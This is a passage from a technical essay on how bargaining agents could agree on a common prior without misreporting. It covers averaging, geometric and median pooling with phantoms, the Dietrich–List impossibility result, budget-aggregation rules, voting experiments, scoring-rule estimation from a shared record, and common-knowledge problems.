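In the example with credences of 0.15 and 0.35, each agent has 0.50 to bet. Agent $a$ bets all of it on state 2. Agent $b$ bets 0.35 on state 1 and 0.15 on state 2. The pool is 1, so the price of state 1 is 0.35. At this price $b$ expects to break even on either state, so it is willing to split its money. Agent $a$ thinks state 2 has probability 0.85 and can buy it for 0.65, so it bets everything on that state.

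The proof compares a bettor with an agent reporting to the pool. The bettor spends money only on the states where its own probability is highest relative to the price. The agent puts probability only on the states where its own probability is highest relative to the group's. The two conditions are the same when the group's credence replaces the price. With many states, exaggerating a belief therefore means moving reported probability towards the states that the agent thinks the group underrates.

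### When misreporting harms everyone

With two states, the equilibrium is at least efficient, meaning no other credence would be better for one agent without being worse for another. With three states, it can be inefficient. Chambers and colleagues consider two agents with logarithmic utility and the following credences. The reports in the fourth and fifth rows follow from the betting condition above.

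| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's credence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second agent's credence | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Honest average | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| First agent's equilibrium report | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second agent's equilibrium report | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Adopted credence | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both agents would rather adopt the honest average. Under it, each expects a utility of

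$$\tfrac12\ln\tfrac14+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12\approx-1.04,$$

compared with $\ln\tfrac13\approx-1.10$ in equilibrium.

The agents agree that state 2 has probability 1/2, yet the group ends up giving it only 1/3. If both report honestly, the first agent sees that the group gives state 2 the right probability but gives state 1 only half the probability the agent thinks it should have. The first agent can improve the result by moving some of its report from state 2 to state 1, since the second agent will still support state 2. The second agent reasons the same way about state 3, so both end up reporting too little probability for state 2.

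This matters for prior selection because a prior usually covers more than one yes-or-no question. Agents may need a shared distribution over several levels of resolve or military strength, and averaging their reports could then give a distribution that all of them consider worse than the average of their true credences.

### Geometric pooling

Other pooling rules combine probabilities by multiplying them. Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that geometric and multiplicative pooling can be justified on epistemic grounds, while linear pooling can be justified only as a fair procedure. This is a reason to prefer the multiplying rules when reports are honest, but it doesn't make them any safer when agents can gain by misreporting.

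For two agents with equal weights and a single yes-or-no claim, geometric pooling gives

$$q=\frac{\sqrt{r_a r_b}}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}+\sqrt{(1-r_a)(1-r_b)}}.$$

Honest reports of 0.15 and 0.35 give about 0.24, so Target concedes, as it does under the ordinary average. If Target reports 0, the numerator is zero, and the adopted credence is 0 unless Threatener reports 1. Similarly, if either agent reports 1, the second term in the denominator is zero, and the adopted credence is 1 unless the other agent reports 0. If one agent reports 0 and the other reports 1, the formula becomes $0/0$ and gives no answer.

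Under geometric pooling, one agent can veto a hypothesis by reporting 0, even when many others report high credences. If nine agents report 0.9 and a tenth reports 0, the ordinary average is 0.81, but the geometric pool is 0. The veto is permanent, since under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Multiplicative pooling has the same problem, because any product with a zero factor is zero.

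The obvious repair to geometric pooling, forbidding reports of exactly 0 and 1, gives the threat game the same winner as averaging. Suppose that reports must lie between 0.01 and 0.99. If Target reports 0.01 and Threatener honestly reports 0.35, the geometric pool is about 0.07, compared with an ordinary average of 0.18. But Threatener can raise the pool to 0.5 by reporting 0.99.

The outcome in the investment example doesn't improve either. With the same limits on reports, agent $a$ reports 0.01, agent $b$ reports about 0.97, and the group again adopts 0.35. Looser limits make the reports more extreme without changing the result. If agents can report any credence strictly between 0 and 1, there is no equilibrium, because each agent can always answer the other with a more extreme report.

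Limits also don't fully remove a single agent's power in a large group. If nine agents report 0.9 and one reports one in ten billion, the geometric pool is about 0.42.

### Dropping the extreme reports

Dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging, as some sports do with judges' scores, is not a good fix for extreme reports. Target and Threatener make only two reports, so there would be nothing left to average. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) shows that this method doesn't work well in larger groups either.

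Suppose that five agents each want the outcome to be as close as possible to a preferred number, and that these numbers are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. Under the plain average, the first three agents report 0 and the other two report 1, so the outcome is 0.4. If the procedure drops one report from each end, it averages the remaining 0, 0 and 1, and the outcome is about 0.33. The agents are as dishonest as before. An agent who reports 0 may have its own report dropped, but it still affects the outcome by keeping another low report from being dropped.

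No group of agents can improve on this equilibrium by changing their reports together. Dropping reports also creates many weaker equilibria. For example, if all five agents report the same number, no single agent can change the outcome, even if that number is bad for everyone. Keeping only the middle report, by contrast, is one of the rules that resist misreporting.

### Experiments on voting by averages

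Different models of averaging make conflicting predictions about how much people will exaggerate (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011, *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*). Several experiments have since measured this by giving each participant a preferred outcome and paying them more the closer the group's average comes to it. The participants therefore have the same kind of incentive as the two investors, although they report preferences instead of beliefs.

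De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, put 168 students into groups of 21. Each student received a position from 0 to 20 and voted for a number in the same range, and the outcome was the average vote. In equilibrium, everyone below 10 votes 0 and everyone above 10 votes 20. Among the half of students who knew that there was one student at each position, 44.4% of votes were exactly at the predicted extreme and only 8.9% were exactly honest.

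Students with positions near the ends voted for the predicted extreme 58% of the time, compared with 23% for students near the middle, who had less to lose by voting for a moderate number.

The other half of the students did not know how the positions were distributed, and they voted strategically about as often. This suggests that the result does not require agents to know each other's credences. Experience mattered more. Before the students received any feedback, about a quarter of votes were strategic. In the next phase, students kept the same position for five rounds and saw the outcome after each one. Among those who did not know the distribution, the share of strategic votes rose from 30% in the first two rounds to 51% in the last two. The share fell when they moved to a new position, so some had probably learned what worked in one position without understanding the general rule.

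Louis and colleagues ran an experiment with 135 students in groups of five, who voted on a number from 1 to 100. Everyone knew the others' preferred numbers and could watch the votes change on screen before the round closed. With the plain average, the mean distance of outcomes was 4.6 points from the equilibrium and 8.5 from what honest votes would have produced. With the highest and lowest votes dropped, the distances were 6.3 and 9.4. Dropping votes did little to make people more honest. The average vote was 20.3 points from the voter's preferred number under the plain average and 19.5 with dropping, a difference that was not statistically significant.

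Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, had groups of five divide 100 units of money among three projects, which has the same form as dividing probability among three states. Sixty of the 120 participants voted under the averaging rule, and only 5.7% of their votes were honest, excluding one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. When participants knew only their own preferences, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

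About 36% of votes exactly matched the equilibrium that the experimenters considered easiest to find, and 49% came close to it. But a single deviating vote changes the average, so only 3% of group outcomes matched the equilibrium. In about 30% of rounds, a different division would have made someone better off without making anyone worse off. Averaging therefore didn't produce honest votes or reliably efficient divisions.

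How hard it is to find the best strategy also matters. For one set of preferences in the same experiment, the equilibrium required some participants to vote for an extreme other than the one closest to their own preference, and only 11% of votes matched it. Threatener's problem is much easier, since any report above 0.4 guarantees a concession.

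## Choosing a pooling rule that resists misreporting

Averaging gives agents a reason to exaggerate because every change to a report moves the result. A pooling rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. For a single yes-or-no claim, the median (the middle report) is strategyproof if each agent wants the adopted credence to be close to its own.

### The median

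In the earlier example, five agents had credences of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35. Averaging led them to adopt 0.2 in equilibrium, whereas the median of their honest reports is 0.10. The agent at 0.35 would like a higher number, but if it reports 1, the median is still 0.10. If it reports 0, the median falls to 0.05, which it likes even less. The agents below 0.10 can't lower the median either, and the agent at 0.10 already has what it wants. None of them has to guess what the others will report.

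This argument requires only that an agent likes the result less the further it is from the agent's own credence, in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The two investors in the previous section had single-peaked preferences, and three such investors would report honestly if the pooling rule took the median of their reports.

The median can also be accurate. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton examined almost 800 guesses of an ox's weight and found that their median was surprisingly close to the truth, according to LMU Munich's article *How groups make good decisions* (2026). The article also describes Dietrich and List's *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation* (2026), which compares pooling methods and concludes that the median does reasonably well overall. The median becomes more accurate as the group grows if the members are competent and judge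 independently. Two agents that learned from similar data get little of this benefit, so the median's main advantage for choosing a common prior is its resistance to misreporting.

### Phantom votes

Two reports have no middle one. The economist Hervé Moulin solved this problem in 1980 by adding fixed votes, called *phantoms*, that belong to no agent. With two agents and one phantom there are three numbers, and the rule adopts the middle one. If Target and Threatener honestly report 0.15 and 0.35, the result depends on the phantom as follows:

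| Phantom | Adopted credence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.35 |

A phantom at 0 makes the rule adopt the lower report every time, and a phantom at 1 makes it adopt the higher one.

Moulin proved that this method covers every case. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, restate the theorem: a rule that treats $n$ agents alike is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences exactly when it has the form

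$$\text{median}(r_1,\dots,r_n,\alpha_0,\dots,\alpha_n),$$

where the $r_i$ are the reports and the $\alpha_k$ are phantoms in increasing order. If the group must adopt any credence that all its members share, then $\alpha_0=0$ and $\alpha_n=1$. These two cancel out, which leaves $n-1$ phantoms to choose.

For the five agents above, phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a median of 0.2. Averaging produced the same credence in equilibrium, but here the agents report honestly. Two phantoms at 0 and two at 1 give the ordinary median of 0.10, while four at 0 give the lowest report, 0.02.

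The agents don't have to count equally. In Moulin's more general formula, every group of agents $S$ has its own cap $\beta_S$, and larger groups have caps at least as high as the smaller groups within them. The rule adopts

$$\max_S\ \min\Big(\beta_S,\ \min_{i\in S} r_i\Big).$$

This means that a group can push the adopted credence up to its cap if all its members report at least that much.

Some principals may be willing to name only a range of reasonable credences. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) shows that a strategyproof rule for combining ranges must treat the lower and upper ends separately, much as Moulin's rules treat single numbers. For example, taking the median of each end of the ranges 0.10–0.30, 0.15–0.50 and 0.20–0.40 gives 0.15–0.40. The principals would still need a way to choose one number from that range.

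### Several linked claims

When a prior covers several linked claims, the median can give probabilities that don't add up. Suppose that Threatener's resolve may be low, medium or high, and that three agents have these credences:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second agent | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Third agent | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

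The medians add up to 0.9. Rescaling them to 1/3 each fixes the sum but lets agents manipulate the result. If the first agent reports that resolve is certainly low, the medians become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, and after rescaling, "low" has probability 0.43. The agent has moved that probability from 0.33 towards its own 0.6.

Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove that no repair will work. If the claims go beyond a single claim and its negation, no pooling rule has all three of these properties:

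- *Non-manipulable*: no agent can ever move the group's probability for any claim in the direction of its own by misreporting. Moving it too far also counts as manipulation.
- *Consensus-preserving*: if all the agents have the same credences, the group adopts them.
- *Non-dictatorial*: there is no agent whose credences the group always adopts.

The proof starts by showing that the group's probability for a claim can depend only on what the agents report about that claim. Suppose an agent can submit report A or report B, which both give the claim 0.4 but differ on other claims. If the group's probability is 0.30 under A and 0.35 under B, an agent whose true credences are A gains by reporting B. If it is 0.30 under A and 0.20 under B, an agent whose true credences are B gains by reporting A. Any other difference also lets one of these agents manipulate the result. The two results must therefore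 be equal, and changing the agents' reports one at a time extends this to the whole group.

The next step is to show that the rule must be a weighted average. Let $x$ be the list of the agents' credences in "low" and $y$ the list of their credences in "medium". Their credences in "low or medium" are then $x+y$. The group's probabilities must add up in the same way, so

$$f_{\text{low or medium}}(x+y)=f_{\text{low}}(x)+f_{\text{medium}}(y),$$

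where each $f$ turns the reports on one claim into the group's probability for it. Because the rule preserves consensus, a claim to which every agent gives 0 also gets 0 from the group. Setting $y$ to zero shows that $f_{\text{low or medium}}$ and $f_{\text{low}}$ are the same function, and setting $x$ to zero shows that $f_{\text{medium}}$ is the same function too. Call it $f$. Then $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$, and the only functions with this property that stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums of the agents' credences. The weights add up to 1 because the group must be certain when all the agents are.

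Dietrich and List take this step from older theorems by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway. The step fails for a single claim, where the only other state is its negation and $y$ is always $1-x$, so it does not rule out the median in that case.

The last step rules out every weighted average except dictatorship. Suppose an agent with weight $w$ between 0 and 1 has a credence of 0.5 while everyone else reports 0. The average is $0.5w$ if the agent reports truthfully, but the agent can raise it to $w$ by reporting 1. A non-manipulable rule must therefore give one agent all the weight.

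Giving up consensus preservation doesn't help much. Dietrich and List show that the theorem still holds if the group must respect a consensus only when every agent is certain about everything. A rule that always gives the same answer can't be manipulated, but it ignores the agents' reports.

A more useful solution is to take medians only on a few basic claims, treat those claims as independent, and calculate everything else from them. Suppose that a threat is dangerous only if Threatener is committed and its weapon works. Three agents' credences in these two claims are (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.6). Both medians are 0.6, so the probability of danger is 0.36. The first agent can't pull either median towards its own credence, but it believes the probability of danger is only $0.9\times0.2=0.18$. By reporting 0 for commitment, it lowers that median to 0.2 and the probability of danger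 to 0.12, which is closer to its own estimate. The method therefore resists misreporting only if the agents care more about the basic claims than about what follows from them. In *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List found the same weakness in committees that vote yes or no on the reasons for a decision.

Principals may also want a rule that is *externally Bayesian*, meaning that pooling first and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. For a single claim, the ordinary median has this property because updating on the same evidence keeps the agents' credences in the same order. Adding a phantom strictly between 0 and 1 removes this property. With reports of 0.15 and 0.35 and a phantom at 0.2, the adopted credence is 0.2, and evidence three times as likely from a commitment type as from a bluffer raises it to 0.43.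 If the agents update first, their credences become 0.35 and 0.62, and the adopted credence is 0.35. The principals would have to agree on when to pool, or update the phantom as well.

*Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (Feys, 2026) shows that, with three or more states, the externally Bayesian rules that treat agents alike and meet some mild conditions are geometric pools. None of them is strategyproof for agents that measure closeness by the ratios between probabilities. If the other reports are fixed, an agent with some but not all of the weight can choose a report that moves the pool exactly to its own belief.

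### Rules for ordered outcomes

Dietrich and List's theorem requires a rule that no agent can manipulate on any claim, but agents may care about only some claims. Low, medium and high resolve have a natural order, and a decision often depends only on whether resolve exceeds some level. Laraki and Varloot therefore require only that no agent can, by misreporting, improve the group's probability for any statement of the form "resolve is at most this level".

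Their rules take medians of these cumulative probabilities. In the table above, the agents' probabilities that resolve is low are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, with a median of 0.3. Their probabilities that resolve is at most medium are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, with a median of 0.7. The group adopts 0.3 for low, $0.7-0.3=0.4$ for medium and 0.3 for high. The resulting probabilities always form a proper distribution, because the median cumulative probability can't fall as the level rises.

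The agents can still manipulate the probability of the middle level. If the first agent reports 0.6, 0 and 0.4, the cumulative medians become 0.3 and 0.6. This lowers "medium" from 0.4 to 0.3, which matches the agent's belief, but raises "high" from 0.3 to 0.4, further from the agent's belief of 0.1. An agent that cares about crossing levels has no reason to do this.

Ordinary medians can also leave out most of the group's beliefs. If three agents are certain of low, medium and high resolve respectively, the group becomes certain of medium. Laraki and Varloot's *proportional-cumulative* rule gives each level 1/3 instead. With two agents, however, the rule is equivalent to adding a phantom at 0.5, which can cause a worse problem by permanently ruling out a level that both agents consider possible. If one agent's credences in low, medium and high are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the other's are 0.8,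 0.1 and 0.1, both cumulative medians are 0.5, so medium gets probability zero.

Laraki and Varloot prove that the only rules of this kind that treat agents alike and avoid such errors are those that always use the report at a fixed rank, such as the middle one. Two agents give only a lower and a higher report, so the principals would have to decide in advance which of the two to use every time.

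### Rules for dividing a budget

When the states have no natural order, pooling probabilities is like dividing a budget of 1 among projects. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), by Freeman and colleagues, introduced *moving phantoms*. For each state, the rule takes the median of the $n$ agents' reported probabilities and $n+1$ phantom values, which are the same for every state. The phantoms start at 0 and rise until the medians add up to 1. Freeman and colleagues prove that an agent does best to report honestly if it wants to minimise the total absolute difference between its own probabilities and the group's.

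In Independent Markets, which *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) also describes, the phantoms stay equally spaced as they rise. For two agents they are at 0, $s$ and $2s$. The earlier agents had credences of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). For state 1, the median of 0, 0, $s$, $2s$ and 1/2 is $s$, and the same is true for state 3. For state 2, the median is $2s$ until it reaches 1/2. The three medians sum to $4s$, which reaches 1 at $s=1/4$, so the phantoms stop there and the group adopts (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Under averaging, misreporting led the same agents to 1/3 for every state, which both liked less.

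If the first agent reports (2/3, 1/3, 0), as it did under averaging, the phantoms rise until every state has probability 1/3. This moves the pooled probability of state 1 closer to the agent's credence, which Dietrich and List would count as manipulation. But the total difference between the pooled probabilities and the agent's credences grows from 1/2 to 2/3, so the agent has no incentive to misreport.

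The guarantee depends on measuring differences this way. Suppose the first agent's credences are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the second reports (0, 0.9, 0.1). If the first agent reports honestly, the group adopts (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). If it reports (0.55, 0.45, 0) instead, the group adopts (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The total difference from the first agent's credences is 0.2 either way, but the agent's expected logarithmic loss falls from 0.805 to 0.799. An agent that judges the result by logarithmic loss would therefore misreport. Laraki and Varloot add that total difference does not account for any order among the states, so an agent certain of low resolve would rate a result certain of medium resolve as badly as one certain of high resolve.

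The principals also have to choose how the phantoms move. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) lists several versions, including one called Fan, in which all the phantoms rise together and each stops at its own final position. When the agents with credences of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) report honestly, Fan adopts 1/3 for every state, the result they both liked less. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) considers truthful rules other than moving phantoms, so principals who accept this measure of difference have even more rules to disagree about.

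### Accepting misreports but controlling the result

Principals could also let the agents misreport, as long as every equilibrium leads to the intended credence. Chambers and colleagues work out which pooling rules can achieve this in their investment setting. Such a rule must satisfy *recursive invariance*, which means that the group still adopts the same credence if some agents' beliefs move part or all of the way towards it. The average fails this test. Credences of 0.15 and 0.35 average 0.25, but if the second agent moves to 0.25, the average falls to 0.20. A median passes, because moving a report towards the median without crossing it doesn't change the median.

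With more than two states, the *geometric median* of an odd number of agents' beliefs also passes. This is the distribution with the smallest total straight-line distance to those beliefs. It acts as if each agent pulled the result toward its belief equally hard, whatever the distance. An agent that moves its reported belief straight toward the result still pulls in the same direction, so the result doesn't change.

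Recursive invariance is enough if there are at least three agents and the group adopts any credence that all but one of them share. The geometric median meets this second condition, but averaging doesn't, because a lone dissenter can get its own credence adopted.

The procedure in the proof asks every agent to report the whole group's beliefs and a whole number. If all the lists of beliefs match, the group applies the rule to that list. If one agent dissents, the group adopts the dissenter's alternative only if, according to the others' list, the dissenter wouldn't prefer it. An agent therefore gains by dissenting only when the others have lied about that agent's beliefs. If the lists disagree in any other way, the agents compete on the numbers they reported, and the winner chooses.

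This procedure is a poor fit for prior selection because it has only two agents, Target and Threatener, and assumes that they already know each other's beliefs. Strategyproof rules must also satisfy recursive invariance, but Chambers and colleagues leave open whether any good strategyproof rules exist in their setting when there are three or more states.

### Agents with different tastes

So far the agents have disagreed only about facts. When their tastes also differ, there is much less room for compromise. Bahel and Sprumont (2017), in *Strategyproof Choice of Acts*, study rules that ask agents for both their beliefs and their preferences and then choose an outcome for every possible state of the world. They assume there are at least three outcomes and require that the rule never choose an outcome if there is another that every agent prefers.

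They prove that a strategyproof rule of this kind must choose some agent's favourite outcome in every state. If Target most wants to concede nothing, Threatener most wants a full concession, and both value a partial concession 99% as much as their favourite outcome, the rule can never choose the partial concession.

Beliefs can still affect which agent gets its favourite outcome in which state. For example, a rule could give Threatener its favourite outcome in one set of states and Target its favourite in the rest. If each reports that the other's set is more likely, they swap sets. Both then expect to do better, and neither can gain by lying. But this procedure divides control between the agents without producing a shared credence.

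### Wanting a profitable credence

Target and Threatener differ in this way, which undermines the median too. The median encourages honesty only in an agent that wants its own belief adopted. Target wants a low credence and Threatener a high one, whatever they believe. These preferences are also single-peaked, so Moulin's theorem still applies, but each agent's peak is at the credence that benefits it most. Target therefore has no reason to report anything but 0, and Threatener has no reason to report anything but 1.

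With one phantom at $a$, the median of 0, $a$ and 1 is $a$, so whoever wrote the rule fixed the answer in advance. Target concedes if and only if $a$ is above 0.2. The same threshold applies under averaging, where the pooled value is 0.5 instead of $a$.

Treating the agents unequally doesn't change this. Under Moulin's general formula, if Target reports 0 and Threatener reports 1, the adopted credence is the cap for Threatener alone, which the rule's designer also chose. Adding more agents doesn't help either. If $k$ out of $n$ agents report 1 and the rest report 0, the median with phantoms is $\alpha_k$, which shows how many agents are on each side but not what any of them believes.

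Rewarding accuracy would help only if the reward were large enough to compete with an agent's *outside stake*, which is what else it gains or loses from the adopted credence. Suppose an agent with credence $p$ loses $100(q-p)^2$ when the group adopts $q$, and Target also loses $20q$. Target's total loss is lowest at $q=p-0.1$, so a Target that believes 0.15 reports 0.05. If Threatener can choose its demand after seeing $q$, Target stands to lose almost $100q$ instead of $20q$. Its total loss would then be lowest at about $q=p-0.5$, but credences can't be negative, so it reports 0. A Threatener that believes 0.35 and gains $100q$ reports 0.85. Any phantom between those two reports becomes the adopted credence.

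Strategyproof rules remain useful among agents on the same side. Several principals whose agents might all face the same Threatener could use a median to decide how seriously to take it, provided each principal wants the group to act on the credence that principal thinks correct. Between Target and Threatener, the phantom alone determines the result. Feys describes a rule fixed in advance as aggregation the designer has already done, which leaves open who decides. To choose $a$, the principals need a basis that doesn't depend on either agent's report, such as data both agents have already seen.

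## Computing one credence from data both agents have seen

Clifton's 2020 post proposes using such data directly. The principals agree in advance on a loss $L$. Both agents then adopt the credence with the lowest loss on the *shared record*, which is the data that both have observed and know each other to have observed. If $H$ is the shared record, the common credence is

$$p(H)=\arg\min_{p}\,L(p,H),$$

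where "arg min" means the value of $p$ that makes the loss smallest. No report enters the formula, so neither agent can change the result by misreporting its credence. An agent could still stage encounters to distort the record, and the principals may disagree about the loss.

### The procedure step by step

The post gives the formula and leaves the details open. Two agents that run the calculation separately will get the same number only if their principals have settled everything that affects it:

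1. Define the event. Here it is "the agent making the threat is a commitment type". The definition has to include a way to tell afterwards. A refusal reveals the type, because only a commitment type then carries out the threat. A concession reveals nothing.
2. Fix what counts as the shared record. This could be every refused threat that a public register lists up to a given date. If the threatened agents couldn't tell the types apart, refused threats should include about the same share of commitment types as threats in general.
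3. Fix the *model class*, the set of candidate probability models. The simplest one assumes that every encounter has the same chance $p$ of involving a commitment type, where $p$ can be any number from 0 to 1.
4. Fix the loss.
5. Fix the *starting weights* on the candidates. A candidate with a low weight has to fit the record better in order to win. With equal weights, only the fit matters.
6. Fix a rule for ties, such as taking the lowest of the tied credences.
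7. Freeze all of these choices. A principal that can see which result each option would give will argue for the option that favors its agent.
8. Compute. Each agent applies the frozen formula to its own copy of the record.

### Forty past encounters

Suppose that the shared record contains 40 refused threats and that 6 of them came from commitment types. The starting weights are equal. The total logarithmic loss of a candidate credence $p$ is

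$$-6\ln p-34\ln(1-p).$$

Its derivative, $-6/p+34/(1-p)$, is zero at $p=6/40=0.15$. The total quadratic loss is $6(1-p)^2+34p^2$, whose derivative, $80p-12$, is also zero at 0.15. The following table gives the average loss per encounter, with the absolute difference between credence and outcome in the last column.

| Candidate credence | Logarithmic loss | Quadratic loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
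| 0 | infinite | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.10 | 0.435 | 0.130 | 0.220 |
| 0.15 | 0.423 | 0.128 | 0.255 |
| 0.20 | 0.431 | 0.130 | 0.290 |
| 0.35 | 0.524 | 0.168 | 0.395 |

Both agents adopt 0.15, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so a commitment type makes no threat. Under averaging, Threatener could always force a concession.

The result equals Target's own credence only by coincidence. If Target privately believed 0.6, the formula would still give 0.15. Threatener would win only if the record contained at least 9 commitment types, because 8 out of 40 is exactly the threshold of 0.2, at which Target still refuses.

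The rule for ties can matter too. Suppose the principals had allowed only two candidates, 0.05 and 0.25. Both are 0.10 away from the observed frequency, so their quadratic losses are equal. Without a rule for ties, the agents could follow the same procedure on the same data and still adopt different credences, 0.05 for Target and 0.25 for Threatener. A commitment type would then make a threat that Target refuses, and the agents would end in conflict.

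### What a proper loss does when nobody is paid

Proper losses began as a way to keep forecasters honest. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt to design a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950. In a forecasting contest, the loss counts against the forecaster.

Clifton's procedure doesn't penalize either agent for the loss. The total logarithmic loss on the 40 encounters is 16.9 at a credence of 0.15 and 20.9 at 0.35, but Target cares only about the 20 it might have to concede. Using a proper loss therefore gives the agents no incentive to be honest, but the procedure doesn't need one because it doesn't ask them for reports.

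The logarithmic and quadratic losses agree because both are proper, meaning that their expected value is lowest at the true probability. The average loss on the record equals the expected loss if the true probability were 0.15, the observed frequency, so the average is also lowest at 0.15. Waghmare and Ziegel call this method of estimation minimum scoring rule inference. With the logarithmic loss, it is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a statistical model.

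The principals need a *strictly* proper loss, meaning that only one credence minimizes the expected loss. A loss that always equals 1 is also proper, but every credence ties under it. The choice between strictly proper losses makes no difference in this example. It can matter when none of the candidate models is right, which is one source of the disputes over losses and models.

As the record grows, the observed frequency approaches the true one, provided that the encounters are independent and come from the same population as the next one. With only 40 encounters, the two can still differ considerably by chance. If a quarter of all threats came from commitment types, a record of 40 would show 8 or fewer such threats about 30% of the time, and Target would avoid a concession that the true frequency warranted.

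Such an error doesn't bring back the conflict, since any common value prevents it. A fixed credence of 0.5 would prevent it too, but Target's principal has no reason to accept that number. A credence based on how often agents carry out their threats is easier for both sides to accept, especially if they agree to the method before they know the result.

Minimizing an improper loss can give a credence that differs from the observed frequency. The total absolute error on the record is $6(1-p)+34p=6+28p$, which is lowest at $p=0$. Minimizing absolute error gives 0 whenever fewer than half of the encounters involved commitment types and 1 whenever more than half did. At exactly half, every credence has the same total error. On this record, Target refuses whether its credence is 0 or 0.15. If 10 of the 40 encounters had involved commitment types, the proper losses would give 0.25 and Target would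 concede, but absolute error would still give 0 and Target would refuse.

Other improper losses err in the opposite direction. The cubed distance between credence and outcome also looks like a reasonable measure of error. Its total is $6(1-p)^3+34p^3$, which is lowest when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\sqrt{\frac{6}{34}}\approx0.42,$$

or $p\approx0.30$. On the same 40 encounters, Target would now have to concede.

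More data would not correct either result. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) explains that an estimate based on an improper loss can miss the true probability even with infinitely many observations, but that the truth may still be recoverable if the distortion is known and reversible. Principals who had chosen the cubed distance could square the odds of 0.42 to get odds of 0.18, or a credence of 0.15. They couldn't recover the truth from absolute error, because it turns every frequency below one half into 0.

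### Agreeing on the formula as well as the data

Giving both agents the same data may not be enough, because they can analyse it differently and reach different beliefs. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (Liang, 2019) studies players who see the same data but can interpret it differently. Each player has a *learning rule*, which is any function that turns data into a belief. For example, one rule adopts the mean of the observations and another adopts their median.

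A record of 40 encounters, 10 of them with commitment types and the rest with bluffers, has a mean of 0.25 and a median of 0 if a commitment type counts as 1 and a bluffer as 0. A Threatener that uses the mean expects a concession, but a Target that uses the median refuses.

The disagreement can be large even when every player updates by Bayes' rule. In one of Liang's examples, a buyer and a seller learn about a good from the same list of past goods. Each good has several attributes, and its value is high if every attribute lies within some acceptable range, but the players don't know the ranges. If they shared a prior, the seller would never pay to enter the market. If their priors may differ, and they see 20 past goods with 10 attributes each, the data have a 99% chance of being compatible with beliefs that make entering reasonable. This chance falls to zero as the number of past goods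 grows, but adding attributes raises it.

Agents who have seen the same data might therefore reach the same credence without any agreement between them when the question is simple and has a long history, but questions about another agent's commitments are seldom like that. In Liang's model, the common prior assumption holds again when the players are known to share a single Bayesian learning rule. Clifton's procedure achieves something similar by agreement, because the frozen formula allows only one credence for a given record.

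### Knowing that the other agent has the record

By definition, each agent must know that the other has observed the shared record. To see why, suppose the agents have agreed to forward new encounters to each other. Target observes 10 more refused threats, 5 of them from commitment types, and sends the file to Threatener. The full record then gives $11/50=0.22$, which is above the threshold.

Threatener receives the file, adopts 0.22 and sends a confirmation, which gets lost. Target doesn't know whether Threatener has the file, so it can't count the new encounters as shared and stays at 0.15. If Threatener is a commitment type, it makes a threat, Target refuses, and Threatener carries it out, even though both agents had all 50 encounters.

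If the confirmation had arrived, Target would have known that Threatener had the file. But Threatener would not have known whether it had arrived, so it couldn't have been sure that Target was using 0.22. Target could have sent a confirmation in return, but then Target would not have known whether that one had arrived.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how serious this regress can be. Two players need to coordinate, but only one of them learns which game they are playing. Even after many messages have given them many levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge, they may behave very differently from players with common knowledge.

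Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain the argument with two generals. A general who attacks gets 1 if the other also attacks and the enemy is unprepared, and otherwise loses a large amount, say 10. A general who stays put gets 0. Suppose the enemy is prepared with probability 0.2 and each messenger gets lost with probability 0.01. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared. If it isn't, the first general sends a message, the second confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger gets lost.

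If the second general hears nothing, the probability that the enemy is prepared is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.01}\approx0.96,$$

so the second general stays put. Now suppose that the first general has sent a message but received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, which has probability 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has probability $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$. The first possibility is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case the second general won't attack. An attack would bring the first general about $0.497-5.03=-4.5$ at best, so the first general stays put too.

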